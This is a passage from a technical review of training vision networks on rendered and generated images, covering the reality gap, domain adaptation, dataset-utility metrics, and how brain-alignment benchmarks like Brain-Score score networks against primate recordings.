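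Targeting weaknesses did not help in a larger test with realistic pictures either. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) trained networks to outline camouflaged animals. They made extra images with a generative network that paints new backgrounds around cut-out animals, not with a 3D renderer. They grouped unlabelled photographs by similarity, found the groups on which the model was least certain, and added 1,000 generated images that resembled those groups. Over eight training runs per condition, this beat a random choice of 1,000 images by 0.0024 on a quality score from 0 to 1. The gap had to exceed 0.0069 to be distinguishable from normal variation between runs.

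A poor measure of uncertainty didn't cause the failure. When Dobhal and Singh used each group's true error instead, which nobody would know in practice, they gained 0.0008 over random choice. Targeting the groups on which the model was most certain did no worse than targeting the least certain ones. The same set-up detected a difference of 0.0197 between the method and a weaker way of training, so it could have revealed a large benefit, though not a small one. The experiment targeted groups of similar photographs, not named scene variables, so correcting a known coverage gap might still help.

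### Why the findings on pose disagree

Task2Sim usually selected a single pose. In contrast, Tang and Jia's scores fell by more than 50 points when they fixed the camera, and Ibrahim and colleagues' networks lost 50 points on objects in unfamiliar poses after fine-tuning on a single pose. These results can all be correct, because the experiments differ in the number of images, the downstream task and how they measured success.

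Task2Sim learned to choose its settings using sets of 40,000 images, with 780 object models in 100 categories. That is about 51 images of each model to cover everything that varies. With so few, random poses leave the network few comparable views of each object, and it may learn to recognise the categories poorly. Tang and Jia had 12,000 images for each class, compared with about 400 in Task2Sim's sets. Domain randomization caught up with Task2Sim at 1 million images, which also suggests that the number of images matters. But a single pose isn't always better when there are few images. Madan and colleagues found that covering more viewpoints with a fixed number of images improved accuracy on unseen pairings of car and viewpoint.

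The downstream tasks also differ in what they require. Tang and Jia's test images show objects from all sides, so the network must tolerate changes in viewpoint. Most of Mishra and colleagues' tasks don't require this, because satellite images are always taken from straight above, chest X-rays follow a standard position, and people usually photograph house numbers upright. Orientation can even determine the correct label, since a network that treated all orientations alike would confuse a 6 with a 9. For such tasks, images of rotated furniture teach the network little that it will use, but they would matter much more for a robot that has to recognise a cup lying on its side.

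The third difference is what the studies measured. Tang and Jia scored networks on the task they were trained for, while Mishra and colleagues scored how useful the activations were for another task. Their reward came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares images using all their activations. If a network encodes pose strongly, an image's nearest neighbours may be objects in the same pose instead of the same category, even when a linear probe could separate the categories perfectly. Training with varied poses may therefore lower the reward without removing any useful information. Fine-tuning can reorganise the activations for the new task, which may be why domain randomization caught up under fine-tuning but not with linear probes.

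None of these studies varied the number of poses along with the number of images, the task and the evaluation method. A direct test would pretrain networks on one, a few and many poses, with 40,000 and with 1 million images, and score each on upright photographs and on rotated objects, both with nearest neighbours and after fine-tuning. Rendering 1 million images is practical, since Mishra and colleagues' renderer produced that many in about 12 hours on one V100.

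## Rendered and natural images compared on downstream tasks

As the previous section described, Mishra and colleagues got slightly better results on unseen tasks with carefully chosen renderings than with an equal number of ImageNet photographs. Gan and colleagues had already run a simpler comparison, using their 1.3 million TDW images to test whether rendered images could replace ImageNet in pretraining.

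### The ThreeDWorld transfer test

Gan and colleagues pretrained four ResNet-50 networks, one on ImageNet, one on the TDW images and two on rendered indoor scenes. The indoor scenes came from SceneNet, a public image set, and from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms in which they captured another 1.3 million images. They then fine-tuned every network in the same way on seven sets of photographs, each containing categories that look alike, such as species of bird or types of aircraft. The table gives the share of test photographs each network classified correctly.

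| Test photographs | ImageNet | TDW | AI2-THOR | SceneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Birds | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Cars | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Dogs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Flowers | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Food | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

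The TDW network came within 0.03 of the ImageNet network on every task except dogs. The dog task favours the ImageNet network because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 dog breeds. The photographs in the dog set also come from ImageNet, so the ImageNet network may have trained on some of the test pictures.

Models trained on the two sets of indoor scenes did much worse than those trained on TDW, but TDW's better rendering is only one possible reason. TDW's library also includes animals and vehicles, which household rooms lack. In every TDW image the camera points at one object, as in a typical photo of a bird or a car, while the AI2-THOR images are random views of a room.

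All four networks trained on photographs before the test, so the scores show how good a starting point each image set provides, not whether a network trained only on renderings can recognise photographs. Fine-tuning can make up for a poor start if there are enough photographs. Even the SceneNet network reached 0.77 on the food set, which has 750 training photographs for each of its 101 categories, but it scored 0.06 on the aircraft set, which has fewer than 7,000 training photographs in total.

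Gan and colleagues didn't fine-tune a network without pretraining, so the table has no baseline. Mishra and colleagues did, and on their unseen tasks it scored only about one point lower than a network pretrained on fully randomised renderings. A network can therefore score well after fine-tuning even if pretraining contributed little. The TDW images probably helped in Gan and colleagues' test, since the networks pretrained on other renderings scored so much lower. The difference of 0.02 between TDW and ImageNet is harder to interpret, because it comes from one network of each kind and could be partly due to chance.

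### The reality gap

The reality gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on rendered images is tested on photographs without fine-tuning. It has two parts. The appearance gap is the difference between a rendering and a photograph of the same scene, such as simplified light, surfaces without dirt or scratches, and missing camera noise. The content gap is the difference between the scenes themselves, including which objects they contain, how those objects are arranged and how often each arrangement occurs. Virtual KITTI copies real streets, so it has mainly an appearance gap. A TDW image of a chair floating above a beach has a content gap, which better rendering would not remove.

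Tang and Jia measured the whole gap between renderings and photographs for ten classes of object. They trained networks on the 120,000 repeated renderings or 12.8 million unrepeated ones described in the previous section, then tested them on new renderings and on photographs of the same classes. The table shows the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, with and without strong editing (random cropping and colour changes) of the training images.

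| Training images | New renderings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, unedited | 87.6 | 23.4 |
| Never repeated, unedited | 98.2 | 25.0 |
| Repeated, strongly edited | 94.9 | 42.2 |
| Never repeated, strongly edited | 96.3 | 42.8 |

Fresh images raised accuracy by more than ten points on renderings but by less than two on photographs. Strong editing raised accuracy on photographs by about 18 points. Editing does not change the 3D content, so the networks trained without it had probably relied on colours and framing typical of the renderer. This suggests that a good part of their lost accuracy on photographs came from appearance.

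Other ways of scaling up also reached a limit. As Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled the fixed training set, accuracy on new renderings became almost perfect, but accuracy on photographs hardly changed over the last few doublings. Larger versions of another architecture, Mixer, brought smaller and smaller gains. The standard Mixer reached at most 36.6 percent on photographs, and a vision transformer at most 31.8 percent. These networks date from 2023 and had no pretraining, and later results show that starting from pretrained weights makes a large difference.

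### When synthetic training provably works

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, give a mathematical reason why more synthetic images may not help. They consider two probability distributions over images, *P* for photographs and *Q* for synthetic images, and assume that both follow the same rule for labels. Let *w*(*x*) be the number of times more likely an image *x* is under *P* than under *Q*. If *m*(*x*) is 1 when the network gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, then

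error on photographs = E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*w*(*x*) *m*(*x*)]

If *w* is never larger than 5, the error on photographs is at most five times the error on synthetic images. If *w* has no upper limit but the average of its square is finite, a weaker bound holds:

error on photographs ≤ √E<sub>*Q*</sub>[*w*²] × √(error on synthetic images)

If the first factor is 2, a network with a 1 percent error on synthetic images has an error of at most 20 percent on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that the error on photographs approaches the best achievable level as the synthetic set grows, if the network can represent a good solution.

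The argument fails if the synthetic source never produces some of the kinds of images found among the photographs, because *w* is then infinite. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network can be almost perfect on synthetic images and almost as wrong as possible on photographs of the missing kinds. That network and a good one give the same answers on synthetic images, so even an unlimited supply of them can't distinguish the two networks.

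A guarantee is still possible if the network's output can't change abruptly. Suppose the network gives positive scores to cats and negative scores to bears, and its score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between images. If a synthetic cat scores 3, every image less than 6 units away also gets a positive score. If the true label also changes only gradually, photographs close enough to a correctly classified synthetic image must also be classified correctly. The extra error is then at most the probability that a photograph lies too far from all such images.

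Odunlami and colleagues tested how much worse a network can perform on photographs than on generated images in the worst case, using images from generative networks instead of a renderer. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and used four image generators to recreate them from written descriptions, producing 32,200 images. A classifier could distinguish the generated images from photographs almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets hardly overlap. To create the worst case, they trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified at most 0.5 percent of generated images and up to 99.25 percent of photographs.

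Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated images alone, and those that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on photographs. For one generator, the error on generated images explained 92 percent of the variance in the error on photographs. But this pattern doesn't always hold. In Tang and Jia's experiments, strong editing of the never-repeated images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on renderings while greatly raising its accuracy on photographs, so choosing the training method by its score on renderings would have meant choosing the one that did worse on photographs.

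A simpler experiment shows that the kind of mismatch between training and test data matters as well as its size. Odunlami and colleagues trained small networks on two classes of points separated by a straight line, and gradually moved the training points away from the test points. When the training points moved along the line, they still included both classes, and the typical network did much better than guessing even after the training and test points no longer overlapped. When the training points moved across the line, one class disappeared from the training set, and accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. By analogy, a renderer that makes every surface a little too smooth may do less harm than one that never shows a certain kind of object.

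### Adapting to photographs without labels

When photographs are available but unlabelled, a researcher can use domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled renderings and the unlabelled photographs together. In one well-known method, DANN, a small extra network learns to predict from the main network's activations whether an image is a rendering or a photograph. The main network learns to classify the renderings while making this prediction as hard as possible, which pushes the activations for the two kinds of image closer together.

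Tang and Jia compared DANN and four other methods on the same ten classes, using 130,725 labelled renderings from an older public set, VisDA-2017, and 46,697 unlabelled photographs. They repeated the comparison starting from ResNet-50 networks with different pretraining. The table gives the accuracy on photographs after training on the VisDA renderings alone and after training with the most accurate of the five methods.

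| Pretraining images | Pretraining steps | Renderings alone | Best adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| 120,000 renderings of the ten classes | 200,000 | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| 25,686 photographs of the ten classes | 200,000 | 42.7 | 58.2 |
| Both of these sets | 200,000 | 49.6 | 62.2 |
| All of ImageNet | 200,000 | 40.4 | 52.4 |
| All of ImageNet | 1.2 million | 54.7 | 65.3 |
| 12.8 million renderings of the ten classes | 4.8 million | 55.0 | 65.7 |
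| All of ImageNet, publicly released weights | 600,000 | 57.1 | 69.0 |

Adaptation did not help a network without pretraining. With pretraining on Tang and Jia's renderings alone, accuracy on photographs more than doubled. Adding a fairly small number of labelled photographs to the renderings raised accuracy by another seven points. Tang and Jia call this combination "Big Synthesis Small Real".

Tang and Jia conclude that pretraining on synthetic images worked better than pretraining on real ones. After 200,000 steps, it did beat pretraining on all of ImageNet, but their renderings covered only the ten classes in the test, while ImageNet spread the same number of steps over 1,000. With longer training, ImageNet caught up, and its publicly released weights did best. The ranking also depends on the metric, since pretraining on 12.8 million renderings gave an average precision per class of 69.5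 percent, against 66.2 percent for the released ImageNet weights.

Tang and Jia also made two harder tests, both using networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the first, which has 49 classes, a network then trained on the renderings alone classified 51.9 percent of photographs correctly. The best of five adaptation methods raised this to 61.5 percent, but three lowered it. The second test has 39 classes and photographs chosen for their varied surroundings, such as several objects together or unusual settings. Accuracy was 22.0 percent without adaptation and at most 27.1 percent with it. The same program made the renderings for both tests, so the lower scores must come from the photographs and the choice of classes. This is consistent with a large content gap, because the program puts a single object in front of a random background.

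### What makes the gap smaller

More realistic rendering should reduce the appearance gap, but few experiments change realism alone. Networks trained on Tang and Jia's renderings with strong editing recognised 42.2 percent of photographs, compared with 33.1 percent for networks trained on VisDA renderings. Tang and Jia attribute the difference to their images looking more like photographs. But the VisDA renderings vary only the camera angle and the light, so the greater variety in Tang and Jia's images could also explain the difference.

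*Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 3D models made by people with generated ones. Its network estimates which way an object faces and how far it has turned between two pictures. The researchers wanted more 3D models than people had made, and a better balanced set, so they generated 600,000. A language model wrote descriptions for each of about 21,000 categories, an image generator drew pictures from the descriptions, and another network turned each picture into a textured mesh. The researchers then rendered the meshes from known camera positions, so the angle between any two views is known exactly.

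Training on 40,000 generated models gave better estimates of rotation in photographs than training on 40,000 models from the other source. On two test sets, the share of estimates within 15 degrees of the truth rose from 69.8 to 74.1 percent and from 72.5 to 76.2 percent. Estimates of which way an object faces were about equally good with either source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generated models did better on rotation because they have richer and more realistic textures, which matter for matching details between two views. Their better balance of categories may also have contributed.

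Increasing the number of generated models from 40,000 to 400,000, with the same number of training steps, raised the two rotation scores to 76.3 and 80.5 percent. Accuracy on facing direction rose only from 74.6 to 75.4 percent, but reached 86.4 percent with 600,000 models. Such a large jump after almost no gain from ten times as many models suggests that something else differed in the final training run, so the effect of the last 200,000 models is uncertain.

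Mixing in photographs helps, as Tang and Jia's table shows, but the proportion can matter. In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work by Azizi and colleagues in which adding 4.8 million generated images to ImageNet lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues avoided this by writing more varied prompts for the image generator and changing how the network trained. Each batch contained about as many photographs as generated images, whatever the sizes of the two sets. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their average and spread, kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image. Accuracy on ImageNet then kept improving until there were six times as many generated images as photographs. The training changes could also be applied to renderings, although Yu and colleagues tested only generated images.

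Extra images also need to contain the variation a task requires. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) started with only 362 photographs of simulated injuries, made with actors and medical mannequins. The researchers used several image generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. No generator consistently beat AugMix, a standard method that blends randomly edited versions of each photograph. Many of the generated injuries looked plausible but were clean, typical cases that were easier to classify than the real photographs. Zhang and colleagues point out that with a renderer, people can specify the variation a task needs, whereas a generator has to infer it from a few examples or from its earlier training. They didn't test a renderer, which would have required realistic 3D models of wounds.

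### Predicting whether a set will help

Training a network on every candidate image set takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare synthetic images with photographs and assume that closer resemblance means better training. In *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) checked 12 measures of resemblance against published results for 21 synthetic image sets. The sets fall into seven groups, including driving scenes, aerial views, industrial parts and medical images, and some of the images were generated instead of rendered.

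Some of the measures compare appearance, for example by measuring how similar a vision network's activations are for a photograph and a synthetic image. Others compare structure, for example by counting the point matches a program finds between two images that are consistent with a single change of camera position. When a set had no exact counterpart for a photograph, Bartkowiak and colleagues drew ten synthetic images at random and used the most similar one.

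The best appearance measure correlated with the published results at 0.585, and the best structure measure at 0.545. Neither was reliable across groups. Without the group of industrial metal parts, the structure measure's correlation fell to 0.160. Appearance measures tended to work better where sets differed in light, weather or texture, and structure measures where sets differed in pose or layout. This pattern matches the two parts of the reality gap, though the groups also differ in many other ways.

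Bartkowiak and colleagues then combined one measure of each kind:

score = *aG* + *bA* + *cGA*

Here *G* is the structure measure and *A* the appearance measure, both put on a common scale, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the published results. The last term lets good structure count for more when appearance is also good. The combined score had a correlation of 0.834 on the 21 sets used to fit it. The median correlation was 0.755 when the score was fitted to ten sets and tested on the other 11. When whole groups were kept out of the fit, 19 percent of the tests gave a negative correlation, so the score tended to rank the sets in reverse order.

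Much of the combined score's success comes from differences between groups, which use different tasks and measures of success. Choosing between two versions of a rendered set for one task requires comparing sets within a group. After Bartkowiak and colleagues rescaled the results within each group, the correlation was 0.586 for the combined score and 0.556 for similarity of DINOv2 activations alone. They recommend a final test on real images in any case.

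### Where researchers use rendered images now

Rendered images remain common in tasks where photographs are hard for people to label, such as depth estimation. Depth sensors give noisy readings with gaps and often fail on mirrors and thin objects, whereas a renderer gives the exact distance for every pixel.

*Depth Anything V2* (2024) trained a "teacher" network to estimate depth using 595,000 rendered images, which have exact depth labels. The teacher then labelled 62 million photographs, and the final networks were trained only on those photographs. The final networks therefore learned from real images, while the accuracy of their labels came from the renderings.

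*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several pictures of one scene, from which the network predicts both depth and camera positions. Of the roughly 1.26 million scenes in its training data for this task, 95 percent are rendered. That figure overstates the role of renderings, because most of the rendered scenes are single objects, and the number of scenes doesn't measure how often training used each source.

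Their new teacher trained only on synthetic data, from a wider range of sources than the earlier teacher used. On five sets of real images, the extra sources raised the average share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 91.9 to 92.9 percent, and training at several image sizes raised it to 93.8. The finished teacher scored between 96.6 and 99.8 percent on four sets of real images, about the same as a network trained on photographs labeled by the teacher. The reality gap almost disappears, in contrast to Tang and Jia's results. This is probably partly because the teacher starts from DINOv2, which had already trained on a very large collection of photographs. The test is also easier because it corrects for errors in the overall scale of the depth.

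The benefit of the teacher's labels was less clear in the final network. They raised its camera position score, which runs from 0 to 100, from 11.2 to 39.2 on a set of rendered rooms. On real recordings, they raised the score by 3 to 5 points on three sets and lowered it by about 7 on a fourth. Lin and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate depth in metres, mostly from real recordings. With the teacher's labels, this model produced sharper edges but scored slightly lower on four of five test sets. The score may undervalue sharp edges because sensors give few reliable measurements at edges.

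For orientation, *Orient Anything* (2024) used 2 million rendered images, 40 random views of each 3D model. The newer version by Wang, Zhang and colleagues added photographs from ImageNet3D to its 600,000 generated models. It also handles symmetrical objects, for which a network that predicts a single angle can only guess. For each whole-degree angle *i* around the vertical axis, the network learns a target probability proportional to

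exp(cos(*α*(*i* − *φ*)) / *σ*²)

where *φ* is the direction of a front, *σ* sets how wide the peaks are, and *α* is the number of equivalent fronts. A car has *α* = 1 and a single peak. An object that looks the same after half a turn has *α* = 2 and two peaks 180 degrees apart, and a ball has *α* = 0 and no peak at all. On photographs labelled with one of eight directions, accuracy rose from 72.4 percent for the first version to 86.4 percent. On the ImageNet3D test photographs, the new version did worse than the old one fine-tuned on the same dataset, with 65.2 against 71.3 percent of estimates within 30 degrees.

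A renderer alone can't fully supply orientation labels, because it records how far an object has turned from its mesh's stored position but not which side is the front. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a network estimate the front in many renderings of each model and combined the estimates in 3D. People reviewed only the roughly 15 percent of categories whose models were assigned different symmetries.

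Reconstructing whole objects needs even more detailed labels, because a photograph doesn't show an object's back. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, trained a network to produce a textured 3D model from one picture. The network was pretrained on renderings of 2.7 million meshes, each from 24 viewpoints. It then trained on 61 million images in which a program had pasted rendered objects, often partly hidden, into photographs, so that it learned to fill in missing parts.

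Only the last stage used photographs of real objects. Most people can't build a 3D model, but they can pick the best match from several candidates. Annotators chose among eight candidates and lined up the winner with the photograph, and professional artists built models for the hardest cases. Existing systems supplied most of the candidates at first, but the team's own network improved with each round and eventually produced about 80 percent of the annotated data. The process yielded labels for almost 1 million photographs. The two rendered stages account for about 90 percent of the training, measured in tokens (the small pieces of data that the network processes), if we count only the final round of work on photographs. Chen and colleagues consider the photographs essential for good results on real scenes.

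Researchers also use simulated scenes to teach spatial reasoning to models that combine images and text. *SIMS-V* (2025) contains more than 200,000 questions and answers about 2,500 simulated videos of 1,200 indoor scenes. A program wrote the answers from the known positions of the objects. Fine-tuning on these videos improved models on spatial questions about real scenes without making them worse at understanding video in general. Ultimate3D, described in the first section, applies the same idea to viewpoints in single images and uses a generator to repaint the renderings.

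Rendered images now seem to play little part in general pretraining. *Depth Anything 3* starts from DINOv2, which was trained on photographs, and *SAM 3D* uses DINOv2 to process its input images. *Orient Anything V2* starts from VGGT, whose first stage is DINOv2. *SIMS-V* fine-tunes existing models. This makes sense because free labels were the main advantage of renderings over ImageNet, and they matter much less when a model like DINOv2 can learn from photographs without labels.

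Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests of different starting weights weakly support this division. With random starting weights and all 600,000 generated models, their network chose the correct direction out of eight for 25.6 percent of photographs. The figure was 79.0 percent starting from DINOv2's weights and 86.4 percent starting from VGGT's. But training lasted only 20,000 steps of 48 examples each, or fewer than a million examples. That is very little for a network with 1.2 billion weights and no pretraining, so the test doesn't show what renderings alone could achieve with much longer training.

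## What a brain-alignment score measures

A brain-alignment score measures how well a network's activations predict an animal's recorded brain responses to the same images. Neuroscientists use it to test whether the activations resemble brain activity, since accuracy on photographs shows only that they are useful.

### The ventral stream and its recordings

Visual signals enter the cortex at the back of the head, in an area called V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges. From there the ventral stream runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons tend to respond only to particular complex combinations of features (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*). Studies of brain damage link the ventral stream to recognising objects, so researchers have long called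 it the "what" pathway. But its neurons also carry information about an object's position and pose, which led Xie and colleagues to ask whether the stream might be optimised for estimating those variables.

The V4 and IT recordings they used come from *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* (Majaj, Hong and colleagues, 2015). The researchers implanted three small grids of electrodes in each of two rhesus monkeys, one in V4 and two in IT. An electrode usually detects spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, from several neurons at once, so the researchers refer to recording sites rather than single neurons. The monkeys only had to look at a dot while pictures appeared at the centre of their gaze, each for 100 milliseconds with 100 milliseconds of grey in between.

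For each site and picture, Majaj and colleagues counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the site's response to blank images. They averaged over about 50 showings of each picture, because a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next. Of 576 electrodes, they kept the 296 that responded most strongly to pictures, 128 in V4 and 168 in IT. The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each site, the same form as a table of activations from a network's layer.

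### From activations to a score

Brain-Score, a public platform that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced, turns such recordings into standard tests called benchmarks. Xie and colleagues mainly used its public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the network has to predict | Images |
|---|---|---|
| FreemanZiemba2013, V1 and V2 | Responses of 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 | Textures |
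| MajajHong2015, V4 and IT | Responses at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT | Rendered objects on photographs |
| Rajalingham2018 | Choices that primates make when naming objects | Pictures of objects |

The program feeds the benchmark's images to the trained network, whose weights stay frozen, and records the activations of one layer. It then fits a linear map from those activations to the neural responses, using 90 percent of the images. The usual method, partial least squares, finds 25 weighted sums of the activations that vary as closely as possible with the neural responses, and predicts the response at each recording site from those sums. The limit of 25 keeps the map from fitting noise, since a layer can have far more activations than there are images.

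Next, the program predicts the responses to the remaining 10 percent of the images and correlates the predictions with the recordings, site by site. It repeats this ten times with different divisions of the images. Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise. To estimate the highest correlation possible, the program divides the repeated showings of each image into two halves and calculates the correlation *h* between the halves. Each half contains only half of the data, so a standard correction gives the reliability of the full average:

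ceiling = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

score for a site = correlation with the predictions / ceiling

If the halves correlate at 0.82, the ceiling is 0.90, and a network whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.45 scores 0.5. An area's score is the median over its sites, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), by Brain-Score's developers.

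The program repeats this for each candidate layer and keeps the one that best predicts each area. Xie and colleagues tried 10 layers in ResNet-18 and 15 in ResNet-50, then averaged the scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT. Choosing a layer with the same data used to score it could inflate the result. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) checked for this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by scoring networks on images that Brain-Score keeps private. The public and private scores correlated almost perfectly, so choosing layers this way hardly changes how networks rank.

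Scores for the early visual areas also depend on a small number of images. Gokce and Schrimpf describe 315 texture images, but a later paper from the same laboratory, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), lists 135. Both numbers make sense if 315 counts only the private part, which contains about 70 percent of the images according to *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023). The public V1 and V2 scores would then rest on 135 images, with only about 120 available for fitting each map. Small differences between networks on these two benchmarks deserve little weight.

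### Rendered test images

Majaj and colleagues made the V4 and IT images from 64 purchased 3D models, eight in each of eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They rendered each model with ray-tracing software, placed it on a randomly chosen natural scene, and showed the images in greyscale. The backgrounds carried almost no information about the object, though a few planes appeared against skies by chance.

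The set has 5,760 images at three levels of variation. The 640 images at the lowest level show every object from one standard view at one size, and only the background changes. The other two levels have 2,560 images each and vary position, size and rotation at random. At the highest level, objects rotate up to 90 degrees in either direction around each axis and grow or shrink by a factor of up to 1.6.

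The V4 and IT test images are made in much the same way as TDW-117, which also shows one object per image in a random position and pose against an unrelated background. The main differences are that TDW-117 has colour, many more 3D models, and light that matches the surroundings. A network trained on TDW images is therefore tested on images similar to its training set, while a network trained on ImageNet is tested on floating objects that its training photographs never showed. A good score for the TDW network shows that it can predict responses to rendered objects, but is weaker evidence that it can predict responses to photographs. This limitation is easy to miss because Gokce and colleagues describe the same test set as natural images. Xie and colleagues warn that their networks ranked differently on three private IT benchmarks made of natural images.

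### Similarity without fitting, and behaviour

Representational similarity analysis, which Hermann and Lampinen used to compare networks by how differently each one responds to the two images in a pair, can also compare a network with a brain. It doesn't require fitting a map to each recording site. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used it in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* to compare 37 models with scans of human IT and recordings from monkey IT. Models that were better at categorising objects resembled IT more.

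The two methods can disagree about the same network. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two networks that both detect edges at every orientation, but in the second, most filters detect the same orientation. A fitted map can give the rarer filters larger weights, so both networks could predict V1 well. Similarity analysis without fitting would score them differently, because the over-represented orientation dominates the differences between images in the second network. CKA is also sensitive to how many filters detect each orientation.

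Behavioural alignment measures whether a network makes the same mistakes as primates. In the Brain-Score benchmark, a classifier learns to name objects from the network's activations on 2,160 labelled images. The benchmark then compares the classifier's pattern of confusions on 240 other images with that of primates. Xie and colleagues always used the layer just before the output for this test, whereas the neural benchmarks can use any candidate layer. A network whose middle layers predict neural responses well may therefore still confuse objects that primates tell apart.

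Majaj and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the IT responses to name objects, and compared their accuracy with that of about 100 people. In a version with centred objects and 32 naming tests, the pattern of easy and difficult tests for the IT predictions correlated with people's at 0.87, close to the 0.89 correlation between one person's pattern and the pooled pattern of the others. For V4 the correlation with people was −0.20. These results are a reason to take linear maps seriously, since a neuron that receives signals from IT could compute such a weighted sum.

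### Why equal scores may hide differences

A fitted linear map can amplify weak features. In the earlier example of the cup and teapot, suppose a recording site responds only to the object's angle. If turning the object changes an activation by 1 instead of 5, the map can compensate with a weight five times as large. The map can also give zero weight to every feature the brain lacks. The score therefore mostly reflects whether the network contains the features that the recorded neurons respond to, not how prominent those features are or how much else the network encodes.

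Quite different networks get similar scores in practice. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared many architectures on the Brain-Score recordings. After training, the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found the same with human brain scans. They tested nine architectures, with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights, on scans of 24 people who saw 62 images. Trained networks explained 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. The researchers then adjusted how much each network's features and layers counted, using different people and images from those used to test the match. This improved the match by another 124 percent, and all nine architectures then matched the scans equally well. Because the study began from similarity analysis, the problem arises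 wherever researchers fit the network to the brain before comparing them, not only in regression.

Two networks with equal scores may therefore encode the same features, or they may differ in ways that the fit does not show. They may even predict different parts of the recordings equally well. For example, a network trained to estimate distance could score the same as one trained to name objects without having learned the same features.

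Training and architecture don't fully determine the score, either. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports an experiment on the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. The researchers changed its weights while keeping the function it computes fixed, and steered its IT score from 0.618 to 0.719. On images and recording sites not used for the steering, the range was still 0.039, more than twice the standard deviation between architectures in the 2023 comparison. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for high or low scores, so chance differences between training runs are probably smaller. But a gap of 0.02 between two single networks is weak evidence about their training images, so it matters that Xie and colleagues trained at least five networks for each condition.

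In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to judging models of vision by how well they predict data. They argue that models should instead explain the results of experiments that change one variable at a time to test a hypothesis. A philosophical commentary, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), argues that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. A benchmark on which nearly every trained network does well is unlikely to expose one that works differently from the brain.

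### The replies

Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) defend benchmarks by arguing that models make predictions that can fail, and that many benchmarks together constrain models more than any single one. Some results support them. In the 2023 comparison, VOneNets, whose first stage copies known properties of V1, predicted V1 clearly better than other networks. The score can therefore distinguish a network that has the right mechanism built in.

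*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two parts of IT and found that their predictions got worse as their ImageNet accuracy improved. Training networks to share people's object representations partly fixed this. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that current networks have the faults Bowers and colleagues describe but attribute them to training. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) reply that networks offer a general framework for studying how different abilities fit together, which separate models of single experiments can't provide.

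Better measures may also separate models more clearly. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) used recordings from 141 neurons in MT, a motion area outside the ventral stream. Ridge regression barely separated the models, while a different alignment score separated them much more clearly. The fitted map can also miss a real match between a network and the brain. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features that are mostly inactive. The rewritten activations predicted responses in one person's ventral visual cortex better than the originals did. A network may therefore have the relevant features but score low because it mixes them together.

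The objection is a strong argument against treating small score gaps between trained networks as differences in how brain-like they are, or equal scores as proof of equal representations. It is weaker against large gaps, such as the one between trained and untrained networks, because nine quite different architectures all scored higher after training.

### The plateau

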